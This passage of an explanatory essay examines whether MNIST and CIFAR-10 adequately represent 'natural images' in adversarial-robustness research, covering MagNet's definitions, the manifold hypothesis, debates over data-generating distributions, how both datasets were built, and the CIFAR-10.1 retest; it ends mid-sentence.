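# MNIST and CIFAR-10 as stand-ins for the unknown distribution of natural images

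## What it means to let MNIST and CIFAR-10 stand for natural images

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are two collections of small labelled pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. Researchers use them to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list. Security researchers also use them to test defences against attackers, who can make a classifier return the wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. In much of this work, researchers describe the pictures an attacker hasn't made as ones that "occur naturally". Nobody has a list of those pictures, so researchers use MNIST and CIFAR-10 instead. How well a defence's score on them measures security depends on how well they represent the pictures that occur naturally.

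### Images, classifiers and the distribution behind them

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel needs one number for its brightness, and a colour pixel needs three, for red, green and blue. Digital images often use 8 bits for each value (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*), which allows 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

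An MNIST image is a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale picture of one handwritten digit from 0 to 9. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, according to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the download page of Krizhevsky, one of its three creators. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

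An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072, with the 1,024 red values first, then the green, then the blue. Each list is a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. The sample space, written S, is the set of all images a computer could store at a given size. At MNIST's size, S has 256 to the power 784 members, a number with about 1,900 digits. Nearly all of these images look like television static.

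A classifier is a function from such lists to labels. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels that people gave the training images. The experimenter then runs the classifier on the test set, which the algorithm did not use, and counts the correct outputs.

The usual justification for applying a test score to pictures outside the test set assumes a probability distribution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) begins in the standard way, with a classification task and "an underlying data distribution" over pairs of images and labels. One can picture a machine that delivers a labelled image at each press of a button, some images more often than others. The data-generating distribution describes how likely each labelled image is, and p(x) is the probability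 that the machine delivers the image x. If the training and test images all came from independent presses of the button, the test score estimates the classifier's accuracy on future images from the same machine, but not on images from other sources. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, 10,000 test images give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs of frogs the way they can for a roll of two dice, so we have only samples to work from. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) describes the usual attitude of statistical learning theory, which takes the distribution to be fixed but unknown and assumes no prior information about the mechanism that generates the data.

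### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and it was hard to see.

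Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier, where the arithmetic is easiest to follow. Suppose a program tells 3s from 7s by multiplying each of the 784 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. A positive total means "3" and a negative one "7". An attacker with a picture of a 3 darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total a little, and none of them cancel. If the weights have average size m and there are n pixels, the total falls by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.25 and m = 0.05 (numbers chosen for illustration, ignoring pixels that would run past pure black or white), the total falls by 9.8, enough to turn +5 into −4.8. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically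 move by about 0.35.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes MNIST 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily, because each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and the two remain distinguishable after a shift of a quarter of the range. Neural networks are not linear, but an approximate version of the attack works on them too, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST images.

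Random testing would not have revealed the weakness. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, deliberate changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

Researchers compare attacks by measuring how much they change an image, using a measure called a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another measure, L0, counts the altered pixels. In the example above, every pixel moved by 0.25, so the change has an L∞ norm of 0.25 and an L2 norm of 0.25 × √784 = 7. To evaluate a defence, researchers choose a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make.

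*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines an adversarial example in the common way, as an altered input x′ that is within distance ε of a natural input x and that the classifier gets wrong. The definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class alone, so the classifier's label should not change either. The guide calls such distance budgets "highly limited" as a picture of real attackers, who are free to do other things. It still uses them because the definition is exact and because a classifier that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one, although resisting the restricted attacker does not show that a classifier would resist a realistic one.

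A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each image within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave an image alone. It is also much harder to measure. A few hundred or a few thousand random images give a fair estimate of an average, but finding the exact worst case would require checking every permitted change to every image. In practice, experimenters report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and a better attack can only lower it.

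The most direct way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the training algorithm works on attacked images. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed attacked images into the training of an MNIST network, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

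Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the answer for the image x gets further from its label y. The inner step finds the permitted change δ that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts θ to keep that increased loss small. E is an average over the data-generating distribution. A loss near zero in this formula would guarantee that no permitted attack succeeds on images from that distribution, apart from a negligible share. The experimenters, however, trained and tested on two datasets. In 2017 their best networks reached a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

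Evaluations also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot see inside it. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. They ask for adaptive attacks, designed against the particular defence, and see very little use in any others. White-box testing has since become the most common setting because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

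Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but the terms are not used consistently. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker who can only send images to a model and read its outputs a black-box attacker. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, classifies the same attacker as grey-box. A robust accuracy labelled "black-box" therefore means little without a description of what the attacker was allowed to know.

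### The definitions in MagNet

All of this assumes that the attacker starts from a natural image x, without defining what makes an image natural. Meng and Chen (2017) tried to define it in *MagNet*, which presents a defence that learns what a dataset's images look like and then rejects or repairs inputs that deviate from them. Attackers later broke the defence, but the definitions are still useful because they spell out an assumption that most work in the field leaves unstated.

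A task t, such as reading handwritten digits, has a set of classes C_t, here the digits 0 to 9. A classifier f_t assigns one of these classes to every image in the sample space S, including images of pure static. Meng and Chen suppose that each task also has a data generation process, which produces each image x with probability p(x). The set N_t of natural examples contains every image whose p(x) is "non-negligible". They give the example of a picture of a tiger, which the process for handwritten digits rarely generates.

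The function g_t gives the correct answer for an image, as determined by prevailing human judgment. It returns either one of the classes or the symbol ⊥, which means that the image is unlikely to have come from this task. For example, if the task is to classify digits and the image shows a tiger, g_t returns ⊥. An ordinary digit classifier can't return ⊥, so it must label the tiger as a digit.

On this scheme, an image is an adversarial example if the classifier's answer differs from that of g_t and the image lies outside N_t. Meng and Chen give two reasons for the second condition. Every classifier makes mistakes on natural images, and researchers already count those as ordinary test errors. Finding these mistakes would also be slow, since people would have to collect and label huge numbers of natural images. They add in a footnote that an adversarial image remains adversarial after someone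 prints and rephotographs it, because the process that generates normal examples did not produce it.

This definition uses neither ε nor a starting image, and it sorts some cases differently from the definition in Carlini and colleagues. A digit classifier shown an image of static has to answer with a digit, while people answer ⊥. Static is not natural for the task, so the image is an adversarial example even though nobody has perturbed anything. A sloppy but genuine 7 that the classifier reads as a 1 is not an adversarial example, even if an attacker searched through a million envelopes to find it. Whether a mistake counts as a security failure or an ordinary error depends on whether the image is in N_t.

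A defence, in this scheme, is a classifier that may also answer ⊥. Meng and Chen define when its decision is correct:

| Input | Defence gives the class people give | Defence gives another class | Defence rejects the image (⊥) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image, inside N_t | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Adversarial example, outside N_t | correct | wrong | correct |

The rows differ only in the last column. Rejecting an image counts as a mistake if the image is in N_t and as a success if it isn't. An evaluator who defines N_t too narrowly, leaving out real digits in unfamiliar handwriting, will either credit a defence for rejecting those digits or never test it on them. Because the score depends on N_t, an evaluation needs some way to choose it.

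### The approximation

Meng and Chen acknowledge that the data generation process is unknown, so they approximate N_t by the union of natural datasets for the task, "such as CIFAR and MNIST for image recognition". In the same passage, they report a belief among researchers that N_t forms a manifold of much lower dimension than S.

The approximation cannot be literally correct. MNIST contains 70,000 images, and a 7 that someone writes tomorrow will almost certainly differ from each of them in at least one pixel. It would then fall outside the union of the two datasets and count as unnatural. The experimenters need the set of images *like* those in MNIST, but a list of examples does not determine which other images are similar enough to count. The belief about manifolds supplies that criterion.

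A manifold is a smooth curved surface, possibly of many dimensions, inside a larger space. The surface of the Earth is a manifold in three-dimensional space, and two numbers are enough to specify any position on it. The manifold hypothesis assumes that natural images lie on or near such a surface, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) explains the intuition that only certain directions of change lead from one natural image to another. Changing the background colour can give another natural image, whereas changing pixels at random produces noise. Fefferman and colleagues attribute the low dimension to physical constraints, such as those on images of a solid object seen under different lighting and from different camera positions. Moving the lamp changes thousands of pixel values together, but a few numbers for its position determine all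 of them. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of independent directions in which they vary around a point.

If the hypothesis holds, a learning algorithm can infer the shape of the whole surface from a finite dataset, provided it has enough points scattered over the surface. The hypothesis also gives the defender a way to detect attacks, which is to measure how far an input lies from the surface. If only a few dozen (an illustrative figure) of the 784 directions keep an image on the surface, nearly any other small change takes the image off it. Meng and Chen draw this inference, saying that adversarial examples are off the manifold "with high probability".

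Researchers have less support for the manifold hypothesis than their definition suggests. They "speculate" in their introduction that the data lie on a manifold and "believe" it in their definitions, citing the same paper both times. That paper, *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis* by Narayanan and Mitter (2010), is a theoretical work on how many samples one needs to fit a manifold to data. Narayanan and Mitter measure neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10. The only evidence about images they mention is another group's study of 3 by 3 pixel patches, which are points in nine dimensions and turned out to lie close to a two-dimensional surface. They treat the hypothesis as something to test, and add that finding it false for some data would be a reason for caution with methods that assume it. This gives little reason to accept the hypothesis for whole digits or photographs, though it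 doesn't count against it either.

The word "manifold" also implies more than most people who use it mean. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that people in machine learning often abuse the term, and that a dataset's low-dimensional representation is not formally guaranteed to have the properties of a true manifold. Low dimension and smoothness are separate properties, as two examples from *Computing Diffusion Geometry* show. Three lines meeting at a point, as in the letter Y, form a one-dimensional shape that is not a manifold, while a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional in any useful sense. A defence like MagNet mostly needs the data to be low-dimensional, and a few corners in the surface would probably do it little harm.

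Natural images may lie on more than one surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports evidence, from work by Brown and colleagues in 2023, that images of different classes, such as the different digits in MNIST, lie on disconnected pieces of different dimensions. This affects how a defence should treat a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8, because a single connected surface may contain a path of natural images from one digit to the other, while any path between separate pieces passes through images outside N_t.

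Other papers make the same substitution as MagNet, though few state it as openly. Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker as making small changes to inputs from the data-generating distribution, and add in brackets "e.g. inputs from the test set". Goodfellow and colleagues compare a trained classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on naturally occurring data but fails at points of low probability. The natural data in their experiments came mainly from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that they hardly ever appear in a test set, so they too treat the test set as a fair sample of natural data.

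Some defences depend on this substitution more than others. In adversarial training, the dataset supplies the images from which attacks start, and the budget ε defines what counts as an attack. MagNet evaluates every input by its distance from N_t, so any error in the stand-in directly affects its decisions.

N_t may not be a definite set. Meng and Chen give no threshold for "non-negligible", and it can be hard to tell whether an image belongs to a task. According to Krizhevsky, neither the automobile class nor the truck class of CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, so it is unclear whether a photograph of a pickup is a natural image for that task or one on which people should answer ⊥.

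Even if the set of natural images is well defined, MNIST and CIFAR-10 may represent it badly. The usual test would not show this, because each dataset's test images come from the same collection as its training images and share any peculiarities it has.

Even if MNIST represents handwritten digits poorly, a classifier could learn something from MNIST that protects it on any handwritten digit, and the dataset's flaws would then hardly matter for security. But a defence's score on MNIST alone can't establish whether this has happened. Meng and Chen set each of their MNIST detectors to wrongly reject at most 0.1% of a held-back set of normal images, which also came from MNIST. That limit doesn't establish how many digits from a bank cheque or a phone screen the same detectors would reject.

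## Whether a task has a definite set of natural images

Meng and Chen place an image in the natural-example set N_t if the process behind the task generates it with "non-negligible" probability. This term is less clear for images than for everyday events, where few people worry about a one-in-a-trillion chance, because there are so many possible images. A 32 by 32 colour image with 256 levels per colour channel has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. Their probabilities must add up to one, so the average probability is about 10⁻⁷³⁹⁸.

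### What "non-negligible" could mean

Most of these versions look like static, which a process that produces photographs hardly ever generates, so a real photograph can have a probability far above one in 10⁷³⁹⁸, though still tiny. Suppose a camera on a tripod photographs a motionless frog, and sensor noise makes each of the 3,072 stored values equally likely to land on either of two neighbouring levels. This scene alone yields 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) different pictures, each with a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹²⁵. A cut-off of one in a trillion would exclude all of them. It would also limit N_t to a trillion images, because the probabilities of a larger set would add up to more than one.

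Even with a much lower cut-off, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the most probable images need not be the ones people would call natural. Suppose a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 10⁹⁵ times as probable as any particular sequence of 900 heads and 100 tails, but nobody will ever see it, because there are so many more sequences with roughly 900 heads. Any cut-off low enough to include those ordinary sequences also includes the all-heads one. *Bayesian inference* (2024) makes the general point that in spaces of many dimensions, random draws are unlikely to resemble the single most probable point.

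Something similar happens with pictures. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports a search for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. (A diffusion model learns from a dataset to generate new images, and researchers can also use it to estimate how probable a given image is.) The search found blurry pictures and cartoons with higher likelihoods than the models' regular samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. Images that compressed to smaller JPEG files, which roughly means they had less detail, tended to have higher likelihoods. These are the models' estimates, not the true p(x), but the coin example suggests that the true values could behave the same way. Gravel can look many more ways than a clear sky can, so each picture of gravel gets a smaller share of the probability.

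One could instead define N_t as the typical set of images. In the coin example, information theorists call the sequences with roughly 900 heads the typical set. According to *Typicality, entropy and the generalization of statistical mechanics* (2024), a typical set is a tiny fraction of all the possibilities but carries almost all of the probability, and its members are close to equally probable. This definition would keep the gravel and exclude the blur despite its high probability, which is closer to what "occurs naturally" ought to mean.

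The theorem behind typical sets applies to long sequences of independent draws, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Someone would still have to choose how much probability the set must contain, and working out which images belong to it requires p(x), which is unknown.

Even knowing p(x) might not be enough. Image models often treat pixel values as continuous and report a density, or probability per unit of brightness, which depends on the brightness scale. Suppose brightness x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere, and a second camera stores the same light as z = x². The density on the new scale is 1/(2√z), which is 5 for a dark pixel with x = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with x = 0.9. A cut-off at 0.6 accepts both pixels on the first scale but rejects the bright one on the second, although the scene hasn't changed. *Perfect density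 models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) uses this dependence to argue that even a flawless density model can't be relied on to pick out anomalies, and recommends building in prior knowledge explicitly. Renumbering the brightness levels doesn't change the probability of a stored file, so this objection applies only to densities, while the coin objection applies to both densities and probabilities.

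### Treating the dataset as the set

Equating N_t with existing datasets avoids the cut-off, because anyone can check whether an image is on a finite list. But taken literally, this definition has absurd results. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 90.6% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and its 940 mistakes count as ordinary errors because those images are on the list. If someone photographs 10,000 new animals and vehicles and the classifier errs at the same rate, it will make another 940 or so mistakes. All of these would count as adversarial examples because the new photos are not on the list, even though nobody has attacked the classifier.

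Consider a defence that stores all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with their labels, returns the stored label for any of those images and rejects everything else. If the labels match human judgment, this defence is also correct on every image in the sample space by Meng and Chen's criterion. It would still be worthless, because it would reject every new photograph.

Meng and Chen can't have meant that N_t is only the dataset, because they expect their detector to pass new inputs that come from the same process as the training set. On the charitable reading, the dataset is a sample from N_t, and the false-alarm limit of 0.1% is a rough estimate of how often the detector would reject further digits from the MNIST process. They set the limit using 5,000 held-back images, so it amounts to five false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23%.

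Neither reading addresses images from a different camera. *WILDS* collects ten datasets that cover changes between hospitals, wildlife cameras and other sources. Classifiers with standard training did substantially worse on the new sources than on familiar ones. Those results concern accuracy, not false alarms, but a detector that learns what normal images look like from one source has much the same problem.

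The charitable reading also leaves unclear what the dataset is a sample of. CIFAR-10 could be a sample of small pictures of ten kinds of object, of pictures on the internet in a certain period, or of photographs in general. *Recomposed realities* (2025) describes two definitions of "natural image" from earlier research. The first covers any photograph of any scene taken with a regular camera, and the second covers images whose statistics resemble those to which human vision has adapted. The first definition includes a photograph of static on a television screen. It also includes a photograph of a printed adversarial image, which Meng and Chen expressly deny is natural. CIFAR-10's 60,000 images fit both definitions, so they can't be used to determine which is right.

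### Whether there is a distribution to sample from

The data-generating process may itself be a fiction. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that true data-generating distributions do not exist. They list the paper for FAccT 2026, a computing conference on fairness and accountability.

The belief in real probabilities is strongest for games of chance. The odds at roulette look like a physical fact because any further information players can get hardly changes them. Höltgen and Williamson deny that this stability makes the odds part of the world. They also reject an appeal to quantum mechanics, partly because physicists can interpret it deterministically, and partly because nobody could use it to compute the probability of an everyday event.

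Höltgen and Williamson argue that if the distribution is defined as the record of a whole population, of which the dataset is a part, it depends on who counts as the population and over what period. They trained models to predict incomes from US census data, some on the latest year and some on the latest four. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, but for around 10% of people their predictions differed by at least 10%. The definition is even less useful when records are so detailed that few people share a profile. If only three people share a profile and two of them default on a loan, the "true" probability of default for that profile is two thirds, but a sensible lender would not want a model to learn that number.

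Images are an extreme case of this. With 3,072 values per picture, practically every photograph is unique. In a finite record of N different photographs, each has probability 1/N, and every image that nobody has taken has probability zero. The set of natural examples is then again the list of recorded examples, with the same absurd results.

Höltgen and Williamson would keep the population and drop the distribution. They imagine an urn with a finite number of labelled examples, from which someone draws a training set without putting anything back, and they prove that learning still works for most draws. Let l be the number of training examples, and let at least as many remain in the urn. Let h be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For two-class problems, the share of draws in which any classifier's error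 rate on the remaining examples differs from its training error by more than ε (here a gap between error rates, not a perturbation budget) is below

9 × (2l)^h / h! × e^(−ε²l/4)

With 60,000 training examples, a very simple family with h = 10, and a gap of 10 percentage points, the bound is about one draw in 10²⁰. With h = 1,000, the bound is useless for any gap under about 62 points, and large neural networks have far higher values of h. The classical theorem, which assumes a distribution, has the same weakness, so dropping that assumption loses almost nothing here.

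The theorem shows by counting that bad draws are rare, but not whether a particular researcher's draw is one of them. If people chose the training images by hand, it may be. To conclude that it probably isn't, one has to assume that all draws were equally likely. That assumption brings probability back in, but people can check it against how the data were collected. The urn has an advantage for a security evaluation because "every envelope this sorting office will scan next year" is a definite set, unlike "every digit with non-negligible probability".

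Höltgen and Williamson limit their practical advice to data about people. They accept distributions as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and random number generators, and they add in a footnote that many languages may be stable enough for assuming a distribution to be harmless. Digits and photographs don't clearly belong with either kind of data. Handwriting is a convention much like a language. It is stable within one school system but different in another, where people may put a bar through their 7s. Photographs depend a good deal on physics. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes Ruderman and Bialek's study of pictures showing mainly trees, rocks and a stream. They averaged the contrast over blocks of 1, 2, 4 and up to 32 pixels a side. After they adjusted for overall spread, the distribution of contrasts was the same at every block size. Researchers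 have found this scaling in quite different collections of natural images.

So some features of photographs are very stable. But the scaling doesn't determine how often people photograph frogs or what cars look like in a given decade, which depend on society. The correct label for a given picture hardly changes over time, but N_t depends entirely on which pictures turn up, and that does change.

### What the idealisation is good for

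Most researchers who assume a distribution would probably agree that it is an idealisation, but still use it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, show why that can be reasonable. They assume a "true" distribution over labelled images because it lets them treat a test score as an estimate of accuracy on new images, provided the classifier does not depend on the test set.

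They admit that researchers usually lack a precise definition of this distribution. Instead, they repeat the steps CIFAR-10's creators used to choose images, and assume that this samples from the same distribution. This assumption gives a testable prediction, that accuracy on the two test sets should be the same apart from sampling error. Without some such assumption, a difference between the two scores would be hard to interpret. This matters because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new method in machine learning now rests largely on beating earlier benchmark scores.

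This defence works for averages, because an experimenter can estimate an average from draws without knowing the probability of any one image. But deciding whether an image belongs to N_t requires a judgement about that image alone, and 10,000 draws give almost no information about the probability of an image that isn't among them. The idealisation is therefore much safer for reporting clean accuracy than for detecting which inputs are natural.

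### Attackers choose their inputs

All of this concerns images that nobody chose in order to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that attackers do not draw their inputs from a distribution. They take adversarial examples to be inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, a definition that doesn't mention natural images. They sort attacks by what the attacker may submit.

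| What the attacker may submit | Who picks the starting image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change nobody can notice | Chance | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Chance | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine | The attacker | Disguise that passes security guards |
| Anything with the required content | The attacker | Advertisement in an image attached to spam |
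| Anything at all | The attacker | Fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

More than fifty papers on defences, including MagNet, follow rules closest to the top row, where the attacker gets a random starting image and a perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that would restrict an attacker in this way and found none. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no starting image to measure a distance from. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of making a small change to how it looks.

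The simplest example from Gilmer and colleagues is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered natural images until the classifier gets one wrong. Against Meng and Chen's unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a 9.4% error rate, this would take about eleven tries on average. Meng and Chen leave such mistakes out partly because images are laborious to label, but that hardly matters here, since an attacker with a few dozen photographs already knows what they show. Users of a phone app that detects hot dogs fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone, apparently without any expertise. Many defences help this attacker by raising the error rate on unaltered images, and Gilmer and colleagues count MagNet among these defences.

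They also tested the MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues, then the best available under the usual rules. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to zero, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network.

If an attacker follows a fixed recipe, the recipe defines a distribution, and a defender can collect examples and train on them. But an attacker who adapts to the defence changes the inputs each time the defence changes, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. This objection is more basic than the complaint about unrealistic rules, and it holds whether or not one accepts Höltgen and Williamson's argument.

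Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, takes a partly different view in the same paper. He would keep test distributions but make them resemble actual use, including how often an attacker is present. In one comparison, a defence called adversarial logit pairing beat an undefended network only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also points out that rarity is no protection, because the images an attack produces can occupy a vanishingly small part of the space and still be easy to find.

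Experimenters who study small perturbations have a good reply to part of this objection, which is that they need natural starting images to know the right answers. They can give the label of a 7 to the images close to it, and so score millions of attacked images without anyone looking at them. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. By their account, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the toy measure directly and did not seem to carry over.

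The reply justifies less than it may appear to. Any correctly labelled image can be used to label nearby images, even if its own probability is negligible. The distribution matters only when experimenters average over starting images to get a robust accuracy, and that average doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the starting image. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 46%, so an attacker who tries five starting images at random would fail with all five only about 2% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the network could search in private and submit only the image that works.

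## How the two datasets were made, and what rebuilt test sets show

How a dataset was made helps determine which images it can represent. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have fairly good records of who gathered the images, where they came from and what rules people followed. Researchers have also built second test sets from the original sources, so we can check whether a score on the first test set holds on another.

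### The MNIST digits

The digits in MNIST come from a larger collection of handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in the early 1990s. As Yadav and Bottou recount in *Cold Case* (2019), NIST took its training set from the handwriting of 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test set, which was substantially harder, from that of 500 high school students. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who made MNIST in 1994, wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they mixed the two groups.

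They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each. They then brought each set up to 60,000 with digits from Census employees. Finally they cut the test set to 10,000, possibly because computers of the time handled large files slowly, and the other 50,000 digits were lost.

No writer appears in both the training and test sets, so an MNIST score measures how well a classifier handles new people's handwriting. But the official test set has few writers. Its makers took the Census digits in consecutive order, so 4,999 of its digits come from just 48 Census employees, and the other 5,001 come from students. They chose the training set's Census digits the same way. At roughly 100 digits per writer, those 30,950 digits would come from about 300 of the 2,000 employees, and all of MNIST would come from about 850 people.

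MNIST is also the output of one computer program. NIST stored its characters as 128 by 128 pixel images in pure black and white. MNIST's creators shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 box, which produced grey pixels along the edges, and placed it in a 28 by 28 frame according to its centre of mass. A rounding error in the last step left the average digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou report that classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. Another flaw in the program left faint periodic patterns in the dark parts of thick strokes.

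MNIST is a sample of digits that Census employees and high school students wrote for NIST around 1990, and that one program then resized and slightly misplaced. It represents handwritten digits in general only to the extent that other writers and other software would produce similar images. A defence that learns what normal digits look like, as MagNet does, may also learn the program's quirks as normal.

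### The CIFAR-10 pictures

CIFAR-10 is a small, cleaned-up part of a collection called Tiny Images. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described the billions of pictures online as a "dense sampling of the visual world". They collected 79,302,017 of them, each loosely labelled with one of 75,062 English nouns from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning.

*Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how the images were collected. The collectors typed each noun into several search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results. They removed exact duplicates and images that were mostly white, which tended to be synthetic figures rather than photographs. Then they shrank the remaining images to 32 by 32 pixels. They used the search term as each image's label, but these labels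 were extremely unreliable.

To get reliable labels, Krizhevsky and his colleagues paid students by the hour to go through the results. Each student took one class and looked at the pictures found under its name and under more specific terms, such as "cargo ship" and "frigate" for ships. Students judged a picture mainly by whether they would be quite likely to give the class name if asked for a single basic category for the main object. They were to reject pictures with several equally prominent objects, but keep those with unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects or cluttered backgrounds. According to their instruction sheet, wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out. They could also accept fairly photorealistic drawings, so CIFAR-10 does not consist entirely of photographs.

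The researchers then checked every label themselves. They removed near-copies by measuring the L2 distance between images, with a threshold loose enough to catch the same picture saved twice as a JPEG. They ended up with 6,000 images per class and randomly chose 5,000 of them for training. The equal class sizes are a design choice and don't reflect how common frogs or cars are in the world.

The mix within each class is odder. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search term, which was easy because each image has an exact copy in Tiny Images. The most common term in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber", which accounts for about 9% of the images, and "stealth_fighter" brings the total to 17%. By their counts, about 35% of the birds came from terms for species that cannot fly, such as cassowaries, ostriches and emus. A fifth of the horses came from separate searches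 for three spellings of one breed, "lipizzan", "lippizan" and "lippizaner". A few of the cats came from the terms "nougat" and "bedspread".

CIFAR-10 is a sample of what search engines returned for English nouns before 2009, filtered by students for pictures that are easy to name. It also reflects the habits of photographers. Krizhevsky found that colours on opposite sides of a picture tend to match, and suggested that this is because people hold the camera level and centre the main object. This does not make CIFAR-10 a bad dataset for comparing learning algorithms, but the claim that stealth bombers are the most typical aircraft is true only of the images those searches returned, not of aircraft in general.

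In 2020 MIT withdrew CIFAR-10's source, Tiny Images, which contained offensive pictures and derogatory terms as categories, and asked researchers to delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020). CIFAR-10 remains in use, and UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page still lists it with a note about the withdrawal. Drawing another test set from Tiny Images would now go against MIT's request.

### A second test set for CIFAR-10

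Recht and colleagues drew a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, from Tiny Images two years before that collection was withdrawn. They used the 25 most common search terms for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One of them took the students' role, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each term and picking similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, following the original instruction sheet. Another took the researchers' role and removed anything doubtful. They drew roughly 2,000 images at random from about 9,000 candidates, keeping the original proportions of search terms. They removed near-copies of any CIFAR-10 image and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

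They then tested 30 existing models, and every one did worse on the new images.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new test set | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout (best) | 97.1% | 93.0% | 2.4 times |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 2.3 times |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 2.2 times |
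| Random features (not deep) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.9 times |
| AlexNet (weakest) | 82.0% | 68.9% | 1.7 times |

The order of the models barely changed. None of the 30 moved more than four places, and a straight line describes the relation between the two scores well:

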